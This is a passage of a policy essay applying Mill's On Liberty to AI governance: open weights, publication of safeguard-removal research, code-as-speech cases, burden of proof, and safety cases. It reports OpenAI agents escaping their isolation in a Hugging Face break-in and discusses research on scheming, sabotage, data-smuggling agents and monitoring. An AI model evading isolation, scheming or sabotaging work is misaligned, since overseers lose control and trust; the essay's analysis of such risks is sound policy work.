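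The US policy puts much of its burden on universities. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which may make administrators more cautious than the policy requires. 王 reports that Esvelt expects much more work for biosafety staff. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as a goal for 2030. They also want suppliers and governments to disclose little enough that an attacker cannot tell which company might let an order through. These aims can conflict, since a legitimate customer whose order is held up has good reason to want to know the rule.

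People who work outside any organisation have the most to lose from vetted access. A volunteer who maintains free security software may need a model like Mythos as much as a bank does, but has no employer to apply on her behalf. Mill worried about similar exclusion when he objected that a certificate would sometimes be impossible to get. The 1851 Act offers a sensible remedy. It let a stranger buy arsenic if he brought somebody who knew both him and the druggist. A developer could likewise accept an independent researcher if established researchers vouched for her by name.

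## The corn-dealer: publishing AI research and model weights

Neither a register nor Mill's remarks about trade cover a developer that gives away its model's weights. The developer can also appeal to the freedom to publish, the liberty Mill defends most strongly. So can a scientist who posts a paper explaining how to get past a model's safeguards. Mill limits this freedom at the start of the third chapter of *On Liberty*, using the example of corn-dealers, who bought and sold grain.

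### The newspaper and the mob

Mill argues that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers are "starvers of the poor" without interference, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer" or hands round a placard there with the same message. His general rule is that opinions lose their immunity when the circumstances make expressing them "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

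The people at the corn-dealer's door are already angry and can act within seconds, while a newspaper reader has time to doubt the article, ask a neighbour about it or read a dealer's reply the next day. The agitator also directs his listeners to a particular house, whereas the newspaper's readers would have to decide for themselves what to do about corn-dealers, and most would do nothing. Mill is not distinguishing print from speech, since he treats a placard handed to the mob the same way as a spoken address, and the content is the same in the newspaper and at the door. As The Spectator's *The tweet police* points out, Mill does not say that the state may punish the agitator for accusing the dealers falsely or for making people hate them. The newspaper may have done both.

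Mill discusses instigation again in a footnote to the second chapter. In January 1858 Felice Orsini tried to kill the French emperor, Napoleon III, with bombs made in England, and the British government prosecuted publishers of pamphlets defending tyrannicide. Mill thought people should be free to argue that killing a tyrant is right. He thought instigating a specific killing may deserve punishment, but only if "an overt act has followed" and someone can show at least a probable connection between the act and the instigation. Even then, he thought only the government under attack may punish the instigator, so Britain had no right to punish instigation against the French emperor.

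The footnote is stricter than the corn-dealer passage because it requires an overt act, while the passage does not seem to require that any violence has occurred. Perhaps Mill thought that an angry crowd was already close to violence, whereas a pamphlet's readers are scattered and a later act is the only good evidence that it instigated anything. Waiting for an overt act would be a terrible rule for engineered diseases, because the act might be the release of the disease. But the footnote is about punishing people for what they urge, and Mill would hardly have required the police to wait for an explosion before stopping someone from giving Orsini a bomb.

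Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, observes that Mill protects the expression of any opinion, even a harmful one, and that this protection is therefore in tension with the harm principle, from which Mill supposedly derives it. Cohen-Almagor (2017) calls Mill's boundaries to free expression "very limited" and criticises the consequentialist reasoning behind them. If Mill protects even harmful opinions, a government cannot justify censoring an AI paper merely by showing that it might do harm. It also needs to show that the paper does something Mill's reasons for free discussion do not protect.

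### What free discussion protects

Mill gives those reasons in the second chapter. An opinion that the authorities suppress may be true, because they are not infallible. It may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never hear it defended will hold the correct view as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Mill adds that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

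These reasons apply fully to a paper that argues for a thesis. Suppose a philosopher publishes an essay claiming that AI companies are so dangerous that sabotaging their data centres is justified. Others can answer her, and those who disagree may understand their own view better by defending it. She would be in the agitator's position only if she read the essay aloud to an angry crowd carrying bolt-cutters at a data centre's gate. An essay claiming that the danger is imaginary has the same protection, even if it persuades a legislature to repeal a useful safety law.

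The absence of a mob is a much weaker reason to protect technical instructions than to protect opinions. Mill protects opinions printed in a newspaper because readers have time to think and to hear the other side. A journal article that explains how to make a toxin more stable also reaches calm and scattered readers, but they cannot refute a recipe that works, and a would-be poisoner who has studied it for a month is more dangerous than one who saw it this morning.

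There is some precedent for separating the two. Niesen explains in *Speech, truth and liberty* that Bentham protected statements of fact less than statements of opinion, and that Mill kept this distinction in his early writings. But the obvious reason for protecting factual statements less is that false ones can ruin people, so the distinction does not quite fit a recipe for a toxin, which is dangerous because it is true.

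Instructions do have a place in discussion, because a scientist who reports a surprising result has to explain how she got it so that others can check it. Mill's reasons for free discussion therefore apply to her methods to the extent that other people need them to test her claim. A dispute about bird flu shows how hard it can be to apply this limit.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

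That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals, but they held the papers back while the argument continued. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

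The papers contained both a thesis and instructions. The thesis was that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals, which some virologists had doubted. Health ministries needed to know this to decide whether to stockpile vaccine, and nobody seriously proposed suppressing it. The instructions included the specific mutations. Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories monitoring wild viruses had to know which mutations to look for, while opponents feared that somebody would use them to start a pandemic.

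The board's first proposal, to publish the thesis and give the details only to scientists who needed them, is a sensible way to apply Mill's reasons. It failed partly because nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified and getting the details to them. Secrecy also made errors harder to correct, as Mill would have predicted. Early reports suggested that Fouchier's virus was both airborne and highly lethal, and outsiders who could not read the paper had no good way to correct the exaggeration. Fouchier later explained that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died.

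AI researchers face a similar choice when they discover a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. Legislators need to know that this is possible and roughly what it costs, but they do not need the program itself. The researchers could publish the finding and share the program with only a few independent teams to confirm that it works. This arrangement would work better than it did in 2012 if somebody chose the teams in advance.

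### Software in the American courts

For almost thirty years, American courts have considered whether software counts as speech under the First Amendment. Their answer cannot settle what Mill's principle allows. Mill would let the state punish the agitator at the corn-dealer's door even though he is speaking, and his principle may still protect the use of software that is not speech if that use harms nobody else. Mill also objects to coercion by public opinion, whereas the First Amendment restricts only the government. First Amendment law is closest to Mill's principle on incitement. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has allowed punishment for advocating crime only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, a test very similar to Mill's.

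Three appeals courts considered software between 1999 and 2001:

- In *Bernstein*, a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without the licence that export rules required. The court held that his source code, the version that people write and can read, was expressive because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never happened.
- In *Junger*, a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court went further and protected source code in general, comparing it to a musical score.
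- In *Corley*, the defendant had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) thinks *Bernstein* supports only the claim that something can be code and still be speech. That claim is much weaker than "code is speech", which is how people often summarise these cases.

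Litigation over 3D-printed guns has since tested the slogan. The company Defense Distributed publishes files that let anyone with a suitable printer make a working plastic pistol that the police cannot trace. In an early round, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let the company post its files while the case continued. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that the majority considered a temporary loss of constitutional rights easier to reverse than permanent harm to national security, and left open whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge thought the government was imposing a prior restraint, meaning a ban before publication, simply by invoking national security.

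In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for a unanimous court that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with music because writing a score does not by itself make anything happen. Under the ruling, courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

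The company lost because it gave too little detail in its complaint about what its files were and how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add more. The court did not hold that gun files fall outside the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) therefore describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November and that the Court had not yet decided whether to take the case.

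### Whether weights are speech

Model weights are much less readable than a program, but the best case for treating them as speech starts from the enormous quantities of human writing they come from. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes a system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data representing its training text. That text is speech, and people choose what goes into it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis infers that a language model deserves as much protection as the speech and the editing that went into it.

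He also denies that weights lose protection because nobody can read them. Nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either, and music is protected even though it states no definite idea. He thinks a law restricting the release of language models would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, but that some laws would meet that standard and the state could still regulate dangerous uses. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026) also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

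Rozenshtein replies that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, but use weights almost entirely to make a computer do something. Even a skilled engineer learns practically nothing from reading billions of numbers. People can learn from studying a model, but Rozenshtein argues, following the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that this does not make the weights speech. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make it speech. If being a good way to teach something were enough, robbing a bank would also be speech, because it teaches bank robbery well.

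In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that a general model can produce almost any statement, including many that neither its developer nor its user believes. They see such a model as a tool for expression, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than expression itself. For example, a state may ban outdoor fires in a dry summer, even if the ban stops protesters from burning an effigy.

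Paradis is right that being unreadable is not enough to disqualify something as speech. But a CD-ROM plays back what somebody put on it, and he concedes that language models generally do not reproduce their data faithfully. His example of the two news channels supports the narrower conclusion that banning one of those models for its politics would be censorship. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would presumably agree, since they say a ban on models criticising the government would be unconstitutional. A law against releasing models that help beginners make pathogens would treat both channels' models alike.

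The law is still unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections of film censors in 1965, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. These protections would put little burden on a careful regulator and make it harder for a careless one to block a model by never answering the application.

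Research papers have a stronger claim to protection than model weights. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that classifying AI research as secret would be "a classic prior restraint". Mill's reasons support the same division. Most papers about training methods are many steps away from any harm, and a government that kept them secret would also prevent people from finding mistakes in them.

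For Mill, whether publishing weights should be as free as discussion depends on what opinion it offers for others to test. A developer can argue in an essay that its model is safe or that open development is better. People download the weights to run them, and Mill writes that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". In the bird flu dispute, the closest thing to a set of dangerous weights was the altered virus itself. The journals eventually printed the mutations, but nobody thought that free discussion entitled the public to samples of the virus. A reader of the papers still needed a laboratory and years of training, whereas someone with the weights of a sufficiently capable model needs only computers.

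The comparison to a pandemic virus applies only to dangerous models, and most open models are nothing like one. Banning all open models would also restrict something close to freedom of thought, since people use models to explore ideas, and some want to do so on their own machines because they don't trust a company with their questions. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using a model at all, though he notes that most people use models that run on a company's computers.

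Governments can also interfere with those users. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)). Nobody had published any weights, and such an order is harder to defend on Mill's principles than a rule against publishing them, because it takes the model away from people who wanted it for harmless purposes.

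### Outside checks and recall

Supporters of open models have a good Millian reply. A developer's claim that its model is safe is an opinion, and people should trust it only if others have been free to try to refute it. People who can only query a model on the company's computers cannot examine its internal workings or test how easily further training would remove its safeguards. Reasoning by analogy with open-source software, the digital-rights group CDT (2024) told the US government that open models have many likely benefits over models available only through a company's service.

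Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, doubt that open weights deliver as much accountability as their enthusiasts claim. For example, the weights do not reveal what data the developer used or what its own tests found. Farahany reports an argument that people worried about bias should favour open weights, which researchers can audit, that people worried about catastrophe should favour closed weights, and that there is little evidence for either policy.

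A dozen independent teams could check a safety claim without the weights being released to everyone, by examining them under secure conditions and publishing what they found. But a developer allowed to choose the teams may avoid its harshest critics, and Mill's invitation is to "the whole world". A developer may also limit what the teams examine or publish, as OpenAI could when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack. A public body could choose the teams instead and reserve some places for researchers who have criticised the company. This would still exclude most of the world, so only a sufficiently dangerous model would justify it.

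Restrictions on open weights became a political issue in the United States in 2026. That July, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid "everything that makes them good". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in such rules, but the main argument for caution does not depend on who makes it. That argument is that once a developer has published weights, "they cannot be meaningfully controlled", as *The Open Weight Paradox* puts it.

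This makes a mistaken release worse than a mistaken delay. Suppose testers need three months to find out whether a model would help beginners make a pathogen with its safeguards removed, and there is a 2% chance that it would. Waiting has a 98% chance of depriving the public of a harmless model for three months, while immediate release has a 2% chance of putting a dangerous one permanently into circulation. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly about the gun files. Three months' delay is a small loss compared with the risk of a pathogen that could kill millions, though a developer could reasonably object to a wait with no end date, since models go out of date quickly.

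Irreversibility alone cannot justify restraint, because nobody can recall a newspaper either. But a newspaper's critics can publish a reply, and some dangerous technical information also has a remedy. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that users can install a fix. The same practice suits someone who finds a way past the safeguards of a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can correct it there. It does not work for published weights, because people who want to misuse the model can keep the old copy.

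## Who has to prove what: liberty presumed or safety shown first

After three months of testing a new model, the testers may have found no sign that it would help a beginner make a pathogen, but doubt that they would have noticed one. Somebody still has to decide whether the developer may release it, and that decision depends on the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

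Suppose developers want to release 100 models, and tests show that 70 are safe and 5 are dangerous but leave 25 in doubt. Developers can release 95 models if the state has to prove danger, but only 70 if they have to prove safety themselves. The burden of proof therefore affects only the uncertain cases, though with frontier AI those may be most cases.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends largely on which mistake is worse. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and criminal courts accordingly make the prosecution prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If one of the 25 doubtful models is dangerous, keeping the 24 harmless ones off the market to stop it would be well worth it if the dangerous model helped somebody start a pandemic, but not if it helped students cheat.

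### The presumption of liberty

Mill's remark that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil" comes from his discussion of trade, which he thinks society is entitled to regulate. The remark implies that even there, a legislator who can't name a benefit of restraint should leave people alone. Mill is more explicit about the burden of proof in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he places it on "those who are against liberty".

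Feinberg holds that, other things being equal, legislators should leave people free rather than impose duties on them. As Edwards explains, only what Feinberg calls a liberty-limiting principle can rebut this presumption. These principles include preventing harm to others and preventing serious offence, so Feinberg would allow some laws that prevent no harm, while Mill would allow none. Preventing harm is not enough to justify a law on either view. The law must also, for instance, be clear and respect basic rights such as privacy.

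Edwards sketches one reason to be slow to use the law, which he calls the clumsiness argument. Punishment hurts the offender's family and employer as well as the offender, and a ban can frighten people away from lawful activities that resemble the banned one. A law against training dangerous models might similarly lead a university to drop research the law allows. If restraint reliably does some damage and nobody can say what good a particular restraint would do, freedom is the better default.

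A state can presume liberty and still require people to show that they can act safely before they act. Such a requirement is itself a restraint, so the legislature has to justify it. Once it has, the burden in each case can fall on the person who wants to act. For example, an examiner can fail a learner driver who hasn't shown that she can drive, without having to prove that she would crash.

Mill accepted far more intrusive laws of this kind, such as those in some European countries that forbade couples to marry unless they could "show that they have the means of supporting a family". He thought such laws might be unwise but did not consider them violations of liberty, because couples who have children they cannot support injure the children and, in an overpopulated country, other workers. Most readers today would find the example repellent, but it is good evidence that his principle allows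 a state to make people prove something in advance when others would suffer from their mistake.

Mill was less keen on compulsory qualifications. He wanted anybody to be able to sit a professional examination, but he thought the certificate should give its holder no advantage beyond the weight the public chose to give it. A patient would then be free to choose an uncertified doctor, a risk mainly to the patient. His position is a weak argument against requiring approval for frontier models, because the people a model might kill cannot protect themselves by choosing another developer.

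### Why developers might have to go first

American drug law has changed its default. Under a 1938 Act, a manufacturer applied to the Food and Drug Administration and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate, and the company never got approval. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. A less persistent reviewer could have let it onto the American market by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that no new drug could go on sale until the agency had explicitly approved it.

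Similarly, the manufacturer of an airliner has to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion hours of flight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed regulating AI the way aviation is regulated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recommends that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size and that the government have the power to block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risks.

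The best reason for putting the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence. A company knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and how often its agents have misbehaved, while outsiders know mostly what the company tells them. California's suit alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. If the state has to prove danger, a company can protect itself by not looking for it. Courts deal with a similar problem in ordinary lawsuits by letting a jury infer that evidence destroyed by one side would have hurt that side's case.

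Developers can also change how safe a model is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models. A company that has to show safety before it can earn money has a strong incentive to make its model safer, whereas a regulator who has to show danger can only describe the model as it is.

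Finally, a developer can still release a wrongly delayed model later, but nobody can recall published weights or reverse deaths. This difference matters much less for a model that stays on its developer's computers and makes small mistakes, because the developer can withdraw it.

### Whether anyone can write a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a broad claim, for example that workers could survive any likely fire, then breaks it into smaller claims about alarms, escape routes and so on, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Writing a safety case, unlike following a checklist, makes the operator look for dangers peculiar to its own platform,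 and it gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company that wants to use an AI agent internally and has to show that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive data. Testers deliberately build versions of the agent that try to do so, and check whether the company's monitoring stops them in an imitation of the real workplace. The company's argument depends on three claims: that the testers brought out the agent's full ability, that the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company was cautious in extrapolating from the test to real use.

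An argument like this, which depends on several claims, is easy to overrate. If it depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

The simplest safety case for a model is that it is too weak to do serious harm. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether models could get around oversight and understood their own circumstances. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. None of the models they tested did worryingly well. But this kind of safety case stops holding as models improve. It has largely stopped holding for hacking already, since OpenAI could not rule out, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that the model was in its top category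 of danger.

When a model is no longer too weak to be dangerous, its developer has to argue that something else makes it safe, such as safeguards against misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) suggests measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then estimating how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The developer can keep updating the estimate after release. For loss of control, the developer might rely on isolation and monitoring. But in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had found a way around their isolation, so any safety case that relied on it would have been wrong.

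The remaining option is to argue that the model can be trusted. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines such an argument for a system trained by debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge. It also lists the problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was convincing.

Anthropic came fairly close to making a real safety case in 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, partly because the model seemed to have no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complicated sabotage undetected. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. The argument that the model lacks the ability will not work for a sufficiently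 capable successor.

Developers can already write respectable safety cases for some dangers, models and uses, but nobody can write one for a system much more capable than the people overseeing it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei, whom he quotes, regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that companies can build AI safely. If Lifland is right, a law requiring a safety case for superintelligence would amount to a ban lasting many years. That may be the right policy, but its supporters should then defend it as a ban, and address the drawbacks of a ban, instead of presenting it as a documentation requirement.

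### Proving a negative, and other objections

An approval regime requires evidence that a risk is below some level, and engineers can often supply that. Opponents of prior approval often object that nobody can prove a negative, but that would matter only if approval required proof that harm is impossible, a standard no airliner could meet.

A statistical version of the objection is more serious. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and they need about three million trials without a failure to show that it is below one in a million. Computers can run that many trials, but the trials have to resemble real use, and frontier models can often distinguish tests from real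 use. A developer therefore needs other kinds of evidence, for example from studying the model's internal workings, but that research is not yet mature.

Safety cases can also fail because the people preparing them assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, in large part because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. An AI company with billions of dollars depending on a release would find it at least as easy to assume that its system is safe.

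Another common objection is that approval protects incumbents. A $20 million safety case would barely affect a company with revenue of $50 billion, but it would take a fifth of the money of a start-up with $100 million. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture, or using regulation for its own advantage, because it supports regulation. Legislators usually respond to the objection by exempting small firms. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its model. It would be better to apply the rule to every sufficiently capable model and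 have the state pay for small developers' tests.

### The precautionary principle

People who want safety shown first often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to human extinction from AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They acknowledge that scientists do not agree on how probable this is, but argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate.

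The Rio wording removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not settle who has to prove what. A group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went much further and declared that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Mill could easily accept the Rio version, since he allows society to act on a probability of damage, but he could not accept the Wingspread version for all activities, because it would reverse his presumption of liberty.

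The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution. Banning a pesticide may let malaria spread, and halting AI research may delay a cure. If the developer has to prove that its model is harmless, one could equally demand that the regulator prove the delay harmless, and neither can. Sunstein would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. That principle fits the risk of extinction, since the worst result of a delay is normally less bad. But someone who fears, as Amodei does, that a dictatorship would overtake a country that paused sees a possible catastrophe on both sides, so he cannot decide by precaution alone.

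AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) makes a more practical criticism. Managing a harm requires defining it, detecting it and designing a measure that reliably reduces it at reasonable cost. Since customers use language models in countless ways and even the developers don't know why a model produces a particular output, nobody can list all the harms in advance. This is a strong objection to making developers show that nothing bad will happen, but a weaker one to making them address a few named dangers, which is all that Amodei proposes. The essay also accepts that a government may prevent a release when there is an unknown chance of genuine catastrophe and "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent.

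### Where current laws put the burden

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 favours liberty most strongly. It requires any state restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Preventing mass death is surely such an interest, but a government with only uncertain evidence would struggle to show that a particular restriction was necessary.

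California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires a developer to get approval. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but not for having one too weak to make its models safe. So developers must supply information, but a state that wants to stop a release still needs other grounds. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act dropped it. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which will make it harder for a company to describe its precautions inaccurately. Amodei groups all three as transparency laws.

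The EU's AI Act requires more of developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer can rebut this presumption only with well-supported arguments that its model is an exception. Otherwise the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It can release the model without permission, but the European Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

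In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed AI rules for the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposals differ sharply on the power to block a release. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block one, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, put much more of the burden on the government than that proposal suggested. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, met the same thresholds of casualties and damage as California's law, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could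 act, by petitioning a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

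The evidence might also be poor. Evaluators would certify themselves and could take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would license evaluators.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that American workplace law lets a court issue an emergency order without first notifying the employer. He thinks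 the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue later, since some AI mistakes cannot be undone. Cimino's comparison seems to support Mowshowitz, because such an order gets workers out of the building before the employer has a hearing. The order lasts at most five days, so the hearing soon follows.

The word "imminent" is probably the draft's worst feature. Suppose a company is about to publish weights that would help a beginner make a pathogen in eight months. The deaths would be months away, but the last chance to prevent them is before the weights are published. A court could interpret "imminent" to cover this, though a better bill would not leave it to the court. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the one that overrides state laws.

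### Letting evidence shift the burden

A middle position presumes liberty until specified evidence of danger appears, then requires the developer to show that it has dealt with the danger. Amodei describes Anthropic's policy in roughly these terms. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks from AI but did not know what form they would take, and worried that legislators would write burdensome rules that missed the real dangers. It therefore supported transparency laws to let governments act precisely once the risks became "more definite". By June 2026 Amodei thought they had, citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

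Mill treats a man convicted of drunken violence similarly. The law may penalise him afterwards just for being drunk, but only because of that conviction.

American law already has a workable version of the rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a strict new limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the regulator had not first shown a significant risk at the existing limit. The leading opinion required the regulator to show that such a risk more likely than not existed. But it did not require death to be likely, and gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant. On this approach, a government would have to show that a model probably raises the chance of a pandemic significantly, not that it will probably cause one.

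A shifting burden of proof is fair to the public only if somebody is looking for the evidence that would shift it. Developers would therefore have to test for the named dangers from the start, while liberty was still presumed, and report what they found. This requirement is also a restraint, but a light one, since it does not keep anything off the market. A company that refused to test could lose the presumption of liberty.

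Legislators should also decide in advance what evidence would trigger restrictions, because otherwise people can argue that each new finding is not quite enough. Suitable triggers might be a trial in which beginners got much further towards making a pathogen with the model than without it, or an agent's escape from a test. Triggers have to come well before the harm, since one that required a successful attack would be useless for pandemics. Amodei worries that early government action is already at least a year behind the technology.

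Good evidence that developers could lose control of a superintelligent system might come too late whatever the trigger, particularly if the system hid its abilities from testers. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer from the beginning, based on a plain fact such as the amount of computing power used or a high score on general tests of ability. The rule would also cover some harmless models, whose developers should be able to rebut the presumption, as they can in Europe.

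When the burden of proof shifts to the developer, it should shift only for the danger in question. A developer whose model can help beginners make a pathogen should have to show that its safeguards would stop them, but it should not have to prove anything about the model's effect on employment. Longer restraints could also require stronger evidence. A regulator might stop a release for five days on reasonable suspicion, and for longer only after persuading a court that a significant risk probably exists. The developer would then have to show that the risk had fallen, whether because of better safeguards or for another reason, such as governments having stockpiled an effective vaccine.

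## Mill's warning about the abuse of preventive power

A regulator who can stop an AI release on reasonable suspicion has a kind of power that Mill accepted but distrusted. He thought it beyond dispute that governments should take precautions against crime as well as punish it. But he warned that prevention is "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than punishment, because someone could represent almost any legitimate freedom, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier.

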